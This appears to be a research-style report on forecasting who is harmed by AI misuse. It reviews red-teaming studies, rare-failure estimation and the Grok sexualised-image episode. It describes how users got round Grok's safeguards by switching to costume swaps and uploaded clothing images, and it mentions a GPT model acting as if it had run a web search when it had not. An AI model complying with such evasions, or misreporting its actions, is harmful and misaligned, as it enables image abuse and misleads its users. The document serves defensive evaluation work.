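Weidinger and colleagues at Google tested whether it matters who attacks and who rates. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States tried to make one of the company's chatbots break its rules. A program generated their instructions by combining a rule, a level of aggression and a type of use. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the target group made half of these attacks. Raters usually belonged to the target group too, but some were outsiders.

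| | Members of the target group | Outsiders | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged that the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Judged that it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Made the chatbot break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Made the chatbot break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

For the two rules together, members of the target group saw a violation in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%. Those figures also look slightly low, because outsiders flagged about 41% for each rule separately. The real gap is probably between four and seven points. Only 17% of the conversations had raters from both groups, so some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations.

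In their written explanations, members of the target group objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to clear a reply because it contained a disclaimer, which a harasser could delete. But outsiders seemed stricter than members when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, so neither group was consistently more sensitive.

Human raters can therefore distort a comparison between groups, just as automatic scorers can. Based on the hate speech results above, if a model wrote hateful text about white and Black targets equally often, white raters would flag 50% of the conversations about white targets and 41% of those about Black targets.

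The attackers' identity made no significant difference, and attacking is the most unpleasant of the three jobs, so there is good reason not to ask targets to do it. This result doesn't rule out that targets write better scenarios than other people, because the researchers counted successful attacks and didn't assess how closely each one resembled real abuse. A realistic request that the model refuses is just as useful to a forecaster as one that it fulfils.

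Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found that identity also affects how people rate images. They divided 637 raters into 30 groups of similar size by gender, age and ethnicity, and had them score 1,000 AI-generated images shown with their prompts. When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, a woman's score was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference, and a Black rater's was higher than a white rater's with a probability of 0.57. When they scored how harmful other people would find it, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. A test that asks only about harm in general will therefore hide some of the disagreement.

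The type of image also mattered. In simulations with five raters at a time, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the "bias" category that the remaining raters would have passed. Two automatic classifiers and raters trained in safety policy also missed far more bias than sexually explicit imagery. The researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters, so the disagreements are probably larger than they would be for ordinary output. Even so, the results suggest that trained raters can adequately judge whether an edited photograph is explicit, but might miss the harm in one that removes a Muslim woman's headscarf.

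Demographic labels may be a poor substitute for experience when choosing testers. In *PLURIHARMS* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Experience of toxic behaviour online was among the strongest personal predictors of a high rating, while race and sexual orientation had no significant effect on their own. This is a reason to recruit people who have been attacked rather than people who only belong to a group that is often attacked.

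The evidence for that is thin, however. All the personal traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for the content of the prompts. The statistical model for traits allowed for differences between prompts, but it treated the 150 ratings from each of the 100 participants as if they came from different people, so it probably overstated how certain the effects were. Participants also rated requests rather than replies, so the study can't show whether experienced raters would notice more in a model's replies.

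### What testing costs the people who have been targets

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that drawing on their own identities and lives exposes testers to particular mental health risks. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these effects in 20 students and graduates of regional universities, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to those from prestigious universities in Seoul. The participants' task was to make chatbots express that prejudice.

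The researchers screened 117 applicants by asking about past experiences of the stereotype and giving a questionnaire on trauma symptoms, and excluded seven people as a result. Participants had a short lesson, then spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot with the help of prompt templates. They filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. In the table, the effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

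| Measure | Change | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Regard for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | | 0.24 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | | 0.71 |

An effect size of 1.08 is large. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about six in seven participants felt more distressed afterwards. The first three results would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for making six comparisons, but the fall in regard for the group would not.

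Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One said it felt as though the whole world were speaking, because the chatbot had learned from society at large. Yet 14 thought the session was too short, and many took pride in exposing the prejudice, though some of them also felt hurt.

The study had no comparison group, so the participants' distress could have come from seeing their own group insulted, from seeing offensive material of any kind, or from doing a demanding task. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask graduates of both regional and Seoul universities to attack a chatbot, and assign half of each group to elicit prejudice about regional universities and the other half to elicit prejudice about something else. Kim and colleagues also took their last measurements on the same day, so they couldn't tell how long the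 effects lasted.

The study also can't establish that targets are better testers. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, but no outsiders tried the same task. Some of the participants' scenarios do look hard for an outsider to invent. For example, one participant who had worked as a private tutor had a chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend.

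Kim and colleagues studied stereotypes rather than misuse, so their findings only partly apply here. The tutor knew who says what, and where, and a harassment victim threatened by a former partner has similar knowledge of the setting and the words. Victims of fraud or secret image-making know less, because the offender hides most of what he does. Testers could well find misuse more distressing to test than stereotypes, because they may be reliving a crime rather than an insult. For example, a woman might make a chatbot write threats in her former husband's style, whereas a graduate testing for stereotypes might make it sneer at regional universities.

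Screening would also be harder, because recent victims of stalking or sexual abuse are more likely to have the trauma symptoms that led to exclusion in the Korean study. Turning them away protects them, but it leaves a panel of people who were less badly affected or have had time to recover. Developers can still learn from those they turn away, either through support workers or from accounts that victims have already published.

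Dividing up the jobs also reduces the harm. A victim can describe a scenario in an interview without ever seeing what the model produces. People who rate images can be given some control over what they see. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, raters read the prompt first and could skip the picture. The Korean participants could stop at any time with full pay, and had a guided breathing exercise, a debriefing and the offer of free counselling. One participant, whose attacks had all failed, said he felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get the chatbot to call him inferior. Kim and colleagues also suggest counting a safe answer as a success.

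### A representative panel or deliberate oversampling

A developer who recruits raters at random from the population may miss small groups. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, a random panel of *n* people includes at least one member of the group with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Group's share of the population | Panel of 20 | Panel of 50 | Panel of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | Almost 100% |
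| 2% | 33% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 78% |

If a group makes up 2% of the population, about two-thirds of randomly chosen panels of 20 testers would include no one from it. Even with 50 testers, more than a third of panels would include no one from the group.

Including one member of a group isn't enough, because one person can't speak for the whole group. Rastogi and colleagues calculated the ratio of raters' agreement within their own group to their agreement with everyone else. The ratio for women was 1.04, so they agreed with one another barely more than they agreed with men. It was 1.12 for Black raters and about 1.4 for young Black raters, whose views were more alike. But a single young Black rater could still be atypical, and overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

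Developers should recruit several members of each group at risk and publish how much the members disagreed. A random panel would need about 460 people to have a 95% chance of including at least five members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. By oversampling, a developer could instead recruit ten members of that group and 40 other people.

As in a victim survey, the developer can then weight the answers for any result meant to represent the public. Suppose six of the ten members and 16 of the other 40 consider a reply harmful. The raw total is 22 out of 50, or 44%. Weighting each side by its share of the population gives 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 40%, or 40.4%. After weighting, the panel of 50 gives about as much information on public opinion as a random panel of 42.

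The weighted figure is useful for judging what the public finds acceptable. For a threat aimed at the group, the members' 60% is more relevant, and the weighted figure barely reflects it, so the two numbers should be reported separately. With ten raters, the 60% for a single reply has a margin of error of about 30 points, so testers need to average over many replies before comparing groups.

Disagreement between raters can be informative. In *STAR*, two raters each gave a judgment and a reason, and if their judgments were far apart, a third person read both arguments before giving their own rating. The team kept all three ratings. A forecaster who took a majority vote would lose the objection of the one rater who recognised a coded insult.

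Developers should oversample testers by experience of abuse as well as by demographic group. At the rates in the ten-country survey of image abuse, a random panel of 20 would have an 81% chance of including someone who reported a digitally altered sexual image of themselves, but only a 21% chance of including someone who reported deepfake pornography. Finding such people with a short screening question would cost less than recruiting a larger random panel.

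Even a project that recruits for diversity can run short of the people it needs. Weidinger and colleagues tried to balance race and gender, but couldn't find enough Asian men, Hispanic men or non-binary people. Of their 313 participants, about three were 65 or over and four were Muslim. That wasn't a major problem for their study, but the same panel would be of little use for testing fraud against pensioners or threats against Muslims.

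Diverse testers also need instructions about what to test. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends combining members of the public with experts to cover more risks. But when Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from three red-teaming exercises by theme, the theme covering women and gender or racial bias was much less common where testers had more freedom to choose their topics. It made up 25% of their own sample, in which the instructions often named a target group, compared with 4% of a sample from Anthropic's testing in 2022 and 1% of one from a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. The DEF CON contestants spent much more of their time on passwords, personal data and questions about how the models worked.

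The people at risk may also disagree with the test's instructions. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) raises the question of who gets to define a problem, and argues for treating the public as a stakeholder in testing rather than a resource. For a harassment test, this would mean letting a victims' organisation add categories of abuse the developer left out, not just having its members rate replies in the developer's categories.

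### What automated testing can take over

The strongest argument against recruiting these testers is that people are slow. One participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had run a contest that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for anyone to read. Programs can generate prompts, send them and score the replies much faster, without anyone having to look at abuse all day.

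But a program that varies existing prompts covers only the scenarios their writers thought of. One of the practitioners found that most of the 100-plus harmful actions in a popular dataset were rewordings of one another. A language model can invent new scenarios, but it has learned from published text, and victims tell few people about much of this abuse.

Automatic raters have a similar weakness. Microsoft found that its own tool works well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less well in specialised fields. The finding on hate speech seems to conflict with the results from Weidinger and colleagues, in which even human outsiders did not flag some of what members of the target group flagged. Both are probably right about different material, since a program can spot open abuse more easily than veiled abuse.

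Prompting a model to imitate the missing raters is not yet a good substitute for recruiting them. Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would. The correlation with the real group's ratings rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low. A larger model might do better, but the developer would need ratings from real group members to find out.

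A sensible approach is to have support workers, investigators and former victims each describe a few dozen attacks, including the attacker's relationship to the victim, the setting, the aim and what made the attack work. Software could then vary the names, wording and target group, much as the program behind *STAR* combined instructions, and send the results to the model thousands of times. People with relevant experience would rate a sample of the replies, especially those the automatic rater had labelled harmless.

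This arrangement also suits the short time between releases. An outside tester with three weeks' access can't recruit, screen and support a panel of abuse victims, and Ren and colleagues found that red teams often start only when a product is nearly finished and managers resist any finding that would delay it. Scenarios don't depend on a particular model, so a developer or an independent body could collect them at a pace that suits the victims and run them on every new release. Helplines and police would have to add new scenarios regularly, because offenders change their methods and a developer may train its next model to refuse the attacks it has already seen.

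## Combine the estimates and check them against what happened

Surveys, matched tests and rating panels give a forecaster an estimate for every term of the burden formula, but some estimates are much more reliable than others. Thousands of test prompts may give a fairly precise compliance rate, while the estimated number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of three. Multiplying the best guesses produces a single figure that doesn't show how uncertain it is. The forecaster should instead give each term a range and use those ranges to calculate a range for the result.

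### From ranges to a ranking

In an invented example, a forecaster's best guess is that AI-written threats will do twice as much harm per person to journalists as to nurses, a ratio of 2. The table shows the 90% confidence range for how far each term could move that ratio, and what would happen if the term were at the low end of its range or known exactly.

| Term | Range around the best guess | Ratio with this term at its low end | Chance that journalists are worse off if this term's best guess is exactly right |
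|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | ÷3 to ×3 | 0.7 | 91% |
| Severity | ÷2 to ×2 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Reach | ÷1.5 to ×1.5 | 1.3 | 81% |
| Compliance | ÷1.3 to ×1.3 | 1.5 | 80% |

To combine the ranges, a computer draws one value at random for each term, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If the draws follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that half the best guess is as likely as double, the middle 90% of the results runs from 0.5 to 8. Journalists are worse off in 79% of the results. Multiplying the four low ends together, and likewise the four high ends, would give a much wider range, from 0.2 to 23, but all four guesses are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction.

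Attempts matter most for the ranking. They are the only term that can reverse the order of the two groups by itself, and knowing them exactly would raise the forecaster's confidence from 79% to 91%, compared with only 80% for knowing the compliance rates exactly. A developer with a month left before release would therefore learn more about this ranking by surveying journalists and nurses than by running another 10,000 test prompts.

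The draws also have to account for correlations between the terms. If nobody knows whether the product will have one million users or ten million, the forecaster should draw one number of users in each round and apply it to both groups, because a popular product would raise both burdens. Drawing separate numbers would make the ranking look more uncertain than it is. Other correlations widen the range. For example, if persistent attackers send both more threats and worse ones, a forecaster who underestimates attempts will tend to underestimate severity too. If those two errors were perfectly correlated, the range in the example would widen to between 0.3 and 13.

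### Scaling a small test up to millions of uses

If a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the true compliance rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a million such requests from users would produce about 3,000 harmful outputs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to estimate risk across a much larger set of requests. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses now may succeed on the five-hundredth try. The paper estimates each request's chance of success, called the elicitation probability, and extrapolates from the riskiest requests in the test to the riskiest ones in the larger set.

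Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the riskiest request's probability of success moves towards zero by about the same factor, and the extrapolation relies on this pattern. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 tries (a base-10 logarithm of −4), and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 tries (−3). The logarithm is now three-quarters of its earlier value. Multiplying by three-quarters again gives −2.25 for the riskiest request in 10,000, or one success in about 180 tries. Doing so once more gives a forecast of one in about 50 for the riskiest in 100,000.

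Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether a catastrophe is possible, but too coarse for comparing groups, since a twofold gap between women and men would be smaller than the error. The method also assumes that users send the same mix of requests as the testers and don't adapt to refusals. But people share wordings that work, so the riskiest request in the set may become the most common one.

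Testers can also measure rare failures by sampling replies from an unsafe model, then weighting each harmful reply by how likely the tested model is to write it compared with the unsafe model. If half of the unsafe model's replies are harmful, and the tested model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, the tested model's failure rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. Sampling the tested model 500 times would have only a 5% chance of producing even one failure. The weights require the probability that the tested model assigns to each reply, which outside testers often can't get.

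Many of the misuses in this forecast are common enough for an ordinary test to measure how often a model complies, as when it fulfils several percent of requests for fake images. Predicting what people will ask for is harder. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) approach this problem by replaying real use. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model labels the replies, and the share with a given fault becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers label real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

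Across three releases and 20 kinds of fault, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between their test set-up and the real product. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

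Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. Both versions are likely to miss very rare failures, because a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of the method.

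If the labels also recorded whom each request was about, this method could forecast attempts and compliance for each group of targets. But Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, so their data would not include Daniel's request, which came with Maya's photograph. They also warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a major change in what a model can do.

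Grok changed in this way in December 2025, when users gained a one-click way to edit images posted on X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Replaying November's conversations would not have predicted this fourteenfold rise. When a product has a new feature, the range for attempts should be wide enough to include a rise that large.

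### What people made with Grok

Fontana and colleagues did the most careful study of what followed. X had refused their request for research access, so they used ten accounts to open Grok's public replies page at random times each day and save the latest conversations, about 20 at a time. They did this from February 19 to March 27, 2026, and then narrowed the collection in stages.

| Stage | Conversations |
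|---|---|
| Collected | 2,039,067 |
| Grok made an image | 51,477 |
| Images still available | 50,041 |
| Flagged by an AI model | 2,643 |
| Confirmed by a human reviewer | 1,526 |

The AI model, Qwen3.5, used the text and pictures in each conversation to classify whether the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. One researcher then checked every flagged conversation and rejected more than two-fifths. The team used only one reviewer to limit how many people saw the material. The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the image conversations. Leaving out the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

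The true share may be higher. Three researchers checked a sample of 200 conversations, half of them flagged, and found that the model had caught over 98% of the requests and of the cases in which Grok complied. But only about one conversation in 20 was flagged in the full collection, so even a low miss rate among the rest could add many cases. If the model missed one case in every 100 unflagged conversations, there would be about 470 more cases, and the share would be 4%. A sample of 100 unflagged conversations is too small to rule out that miss rate.

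Qwen3.5 also labelled the targets. About 86% of the cases had a single target, and 80.9% of all target entries were feminine-presenting, meaning the person looked like a woman or girl in the image. Two human checkers found these gender labels 99.5% accurate. The model labelled 22.7% of the entries as private individuals, 25.1% as content creators and 23.9% as celebrities, but its labels for public roles were only 52% accurate. The checkers also often disagreed with each other on these roles, because a profile and a picture rarely show whether someone is a private person or a minor influencer. The study is therefore good evidence of the targets' sex, but not of how many were private individuals.

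Fontana and colleagues began collecting data after the worst period. In early January, X limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying users, and about a week later it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the period before those limits. The group, which campaigns against online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made from December 29 to January 8. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in 11 days. It also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000, give or take roughly 4,500 for sampling error.

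The fall from 65% to 3% does not measure how well X's limits worked, because the two figures count different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had no access to the prompts, so it counted any realistic picture of a person in swimwear or underwear, including pictures of invented people and pictures users wanted of themselves. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person.

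The early estimates also cannot safely be combined because their definitions differ. Conger and colleagues estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. That figure is a deliberately cautious minimum and comes from a different method than the other group's 3 million, so dividing the two does not reliably show that 60% of the images were of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports a direct figure from a sample of 20,000 images made between December 25 and January 1, in which 81% of the people shown in minimal clothing appeared to be women.

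### A back-test of the surveys and the counts

A developer planning Grok's editing feature in late 2025 could have used two kinds of evidence to estimate who its targets would be. In the 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues, 6.6% of women and 9.4% of men reported a digitally altered sexual image of themselves. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, 41% of the victims were women. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that 96% of the downloadable tools for imitating a particular person targeted women. The next table compares both figures with what happened.

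| Source | Women's share of targets | Women for every man |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of adults | 41% | 0.7 |
| Grok on X | 81% | 4.2 |
| *Deepfakes on Demand* | 96% | 24 |

The count was off by 15 percentage points and the survey by 40, but both got the ratio of women to men wrong by a factor of about six. A forecaster who relied on the count would have correctly expected most targets to be women, but would have expected men to make up 4% of targets when they made up 19%. One who relied on the survey would have wrongly expected more men than women to be targeted.

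The geometric mean of the two ratios is 4.1 women for every man, almost exactly the observed figure. This match is luck, because neither the survey nor the count gives a reason to expect the true ratio for a new product to lie halfway between the two estimates. A product aimed at private chats or at celebrity fans would probably have had a different ratio.

A more defensible forecast would have started from the kinds of targeting the feature was likely to attract. Suppose the developer had guessed that between 20% and 80% of targets would be public figures, and had applied the 96% to them and the 41% to everyone else. It would have forecast that women would make up 52% to 85% of targets. The observed 81% falls inside that range, but the range is wide, and it is easy to choose a sensible method after seeing the answer. To test the reasoning properly, researchers would need separate sex breakdowns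 for public and private targets, which Fontana and colleagues do not report.

The survey counted people and the Grok study counted entries, so the survey's poor result doesn't mean that its respondents were wrong. Suppose ten men each make one picture of a different male friend, and another man makes 40 pictures of one actress. Of the 50 pictures, 80% show a woman, but only one of the 11 victims is a woman. In the Grok study, the two most frequently targeted people appeared in 28 conversations each. The survey also covered fakes made with any tool during respondents' adult lives, but only the fakes they knew about. A forecaster should predict the number of images and the number of people separately, and check each prediction against data in the same unit.

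Grok's refusals, which the study leaves out, may also have affected the result. If Grok fulfilled requests about women at half the rate of requests about men, women would have been the subject of 89% of the requests. The count would then be closer to the true figure for attempts, and the survey further from it. Bouchaud's similar figure from before the limits is some evidence against a large effect from refusals, but it covers everyone shown in minimal clothing, whether or not they had consented.

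### A few users can change the result

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Most had one case each, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%, or about 34 each.

This concentration makes the mix of targets unstable. The share of women among everyone else's targets would be about 76% if those nine users had made only pictures of women, and about 89% if half of their targets had been men. So the headline figure could move several points in either direction if those nine people stopped, or if nine others who chose different targets joined.

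The usual formula for a margin of error treats every entry as independent, and gives about two points for the 80.9%. But a user who has made 33 pictures of women will probably choose a woman for the next one. If every user targeted only one sex, the 1,526 cases would contain only as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the margin would be nearly six points. Fontana and colleagues publish no margin for the 80.9%.

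Forecasters can avoid the mistake by calculating the error by user. They draw 839 users at random from the list, allowing repeats, keep all of each user's cases, and calculate the share of women. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. They should do the same for survey respondents and forum members who contribute many entries. Even this interval covers only chance variation in who used Grok during those five weeks, and doesn't measure the uncertainty for a different product or year.

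Concentration also offers a way to reduce harm. If X had blocked each user after the first confirmed case, and none had come back under another name, 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) would not have happened. Repeat requesters probably account for a larger share of cases than the study found, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations. Someone who made five images would look like a one-time user if the sample included only one of them.

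### Users who change their wording or their tools

People who meet a new safeguard look for ways around it, so a compliance rate measured before release starts to go out of date as soon as the product is public. In the first days of Grok's editing feature, "bikini" was a common word in the prompts Bouchaud collected. After X imposed limits, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

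By February and March, only 5.2% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved swimwear. Specific costume swaps made up 28.4%. Users often made these by uploading a second picture of the clothes they wanted, so the text could look innocent. Another 14.7% involved changes of material, such as making a dress transparent. Three-quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of edit. Users may have switched to these methods, or they may have kept asking for bikinis and met refusals that the study didn't record. Either way, a developer that tested its safeguards only with January's wording would have expected fewer failures than users found. Testers should know which safeguards the developer plans to add and have time to try getting round them before anyone settles on a compliance rate.

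Other users will switch tools. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the forum 4chan, found that Stable Diffusion models produced 42.4% of the images and the Wan model produced 66.5% of the videos. Anyone can download both and run them without a safety filter. The developer of Stable Diffusion cannot withdraw it now. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the first version, released in August 2022, had a filter for sexual content that users could easily switch off. It also reports that early misuse focused on celebrities until hobbyists built tools that made it easier to target others.

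If users move this way, a back-test that covers only X will overstate the harm that X's safeguards prevented. The figures from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest how large such movements can be. After MrDeepFakes closed, one forum's section for fakes received an average of 737 more posts a week than their comparison predicted, though the rise began before the closure. On 4chan's request board, the excess was about 3,300 posts a week.

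Displacement may not affect all targets equally. For still images, *From Celebrities to Anyone* links the choice of model to the ready-made add-ons available for particular people. A user whom Grok refuses can easily find an add-on for a famous singer, but probably not for a classmate, so refusals may protect private people more. This difference has narrowed for video because current tools can animate a single photograph of anyone. Of 1,000 opening posts that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sampled from the 4chan board, 86% asked for sexual fakes, and most seemed to concern private individuals such as girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates.

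### Private harm that monitoring misses

Researchers could study Grok because, unusually, it posted its images in public. Conger and colleagues note that X's January limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. A sample of public replies would not include those images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, which found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

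Some private cases come to light much later through the courts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes a lawsuit in which three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers turned one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs into illegal sexual material.

The missing cases could change the back-test, and the public data don't rule out a change in either direction. If Grok's private users made three times as many sexualised images as its public ones, and 60% of their targets were women, women would make up 65% of all targets instead of 81%. If nearly all the private targets were schoolgirls, the share of women and girls would be higher than 81%, and the forecast would also have missed the group most in need of protection.

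The developer can best narrow this down, because its servers process the private requests too. It could use Williams and colleagues' method, fixing the labelling rules before release and then applying them to both private and public use. It could label the apparent sex and age group of each target and count refused requests separately. No company has such records for tools that people run on their own computers. A new survey of adults and children about a year after release that asked about the past year would capture some of that harm, but only where the victims had found out about it.

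## Publish the forecast so that others can judge it

Maya can't check a forecast that stays inside the company, and neither can a helpline or a regulator. Publishing it before release would let them see whether the developer considered the right groups and, a year later, check whether the forecast was accurate. Developers already publish a lot about their misuse tests, but they sort most of it by what the user asked for and very little by whom the request was about.

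### What developers publish now

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers an image model realistic enough that, without safeguards, it could make more convincing sexual and political deepfakes of real people. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The system could return a harmless picture, block the request or show the user an unsafe picture. The table gives results for one of the two new models in four of the nine categories.

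| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown by the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

A fake nude of Maya might be counted in this table under "Sexual" or under "Other", where OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" together with religious satire, attempts to get round the safeguards and several other things. If a tenth of the "Other" prompts concerned real people, the category's 1.64% failure rate could reflect a rate of 16.4% for those prompts and zero for the rest.

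The samples are also too small to divide further. OpenAI does not report the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, with one unsafe picture from the new model and four from the old one. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and OpenAI notes that none of the reported changes in unsafe pictures is statistically significant. If OpenAI had split the 193 prompts by the target's sex, the new model would have had one failure for one sex and none for the other. The extremism figures are consistent with only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be 7% even though the reported rate is 0.00%.

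The system's filters blocked nearly nine in ten of the sexual prompts. Equal protection for women and men, and for adults of different ethnic groups, therefore depends largely on whether the filters recognise abuse of each group equally well. The card gives no results on this.

A developer may have run a test without publishing the result. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but its published results have no row for minors. An outside reader should record such gaps as "not published" rather than "not tested". The next table does this for three cards from September 2026.

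| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | ChatGPT Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of misuse | Several topics | By policy category | Nine categories |
| Language of the request | Tested in seven languages, but no separate section of results | No breakdown described in the safety chapter | Not published |
| Children as targets | Separate child safety section | A category for sexual content about minors | Extra tests mentioned, results not published |
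| Adult targets by group | No separate section | No breakdown described in the safety chapter | Not published |

Anthropic already reports its model's capabilities by language in a separate section. OpenAI already reports a 95% confidence interval for each result in one set of jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra, which covers biology, violence and hacking. For refusals of moderately violent requests, for example, the interval is 92.5% to 96.8%. Reporting such intervals for fraud and fake images would take more prompts but no new method.

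The cards go out of date within weeks. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and for a classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse.

### What rules and official guidance ask for

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a second draft of voluntary guidance, released for public comment. It covers NCII and child abuse material as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The last of its seven objectives is for developers to disclose how they manage misuse risk, but because the guidance is voluntary, it can't require a breakdown by group. Its legal basis included an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in the month the draft came out.

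The draft applies only to the additional risk that a model introduces, so a developer could follow it faithfully and publish the burden after subtraction without publishing the burden before subtraction.

Two non-profit groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the research institute Data & Society, criticised the first draft for setting aside bias and discrimination. They argued that this would encourage developers to care less about misuse that falls mainly on marginalised groups. They noted that people can misuse a model to discriminate, for instance by asking it for a video game that rewards violence against minorities. They added that the misuses NIST did include already fall unequally. NCII, for example, disproportionately affects women and LGBTQ+ people.

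The second reason is stronger for a forecaster. NIST could reasonably leave ordinary bias testing to its other publications, but a guide to managing NCII that doesn't cover who is in the pictures would miss much of the problem. CDT and Data & Society also warned that remedies can hurt the people they are meant to help, since automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. They wanted developers to consult likely targets from the planning stage onwards. The second draft's scope statement doesn't list bias and discrimination among its exclusions, though it refers readers to other guidance for risks it leaves out.

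European law has more force. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess certain risks every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include gender-based violence and harm to minors, so platforms have to consider who gets hurt, but they don't have to estimate a rate of harm for each group. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. A dated forecast of who would appear in pictures edited with Grok could help answer that question.

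The EU AI Act has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Anthropic lists the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the rules its compliance framework is meant to satisfy. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. NCII and child abuse material appear only as examples of further risks to consider, and the code doesn't require results by target group.

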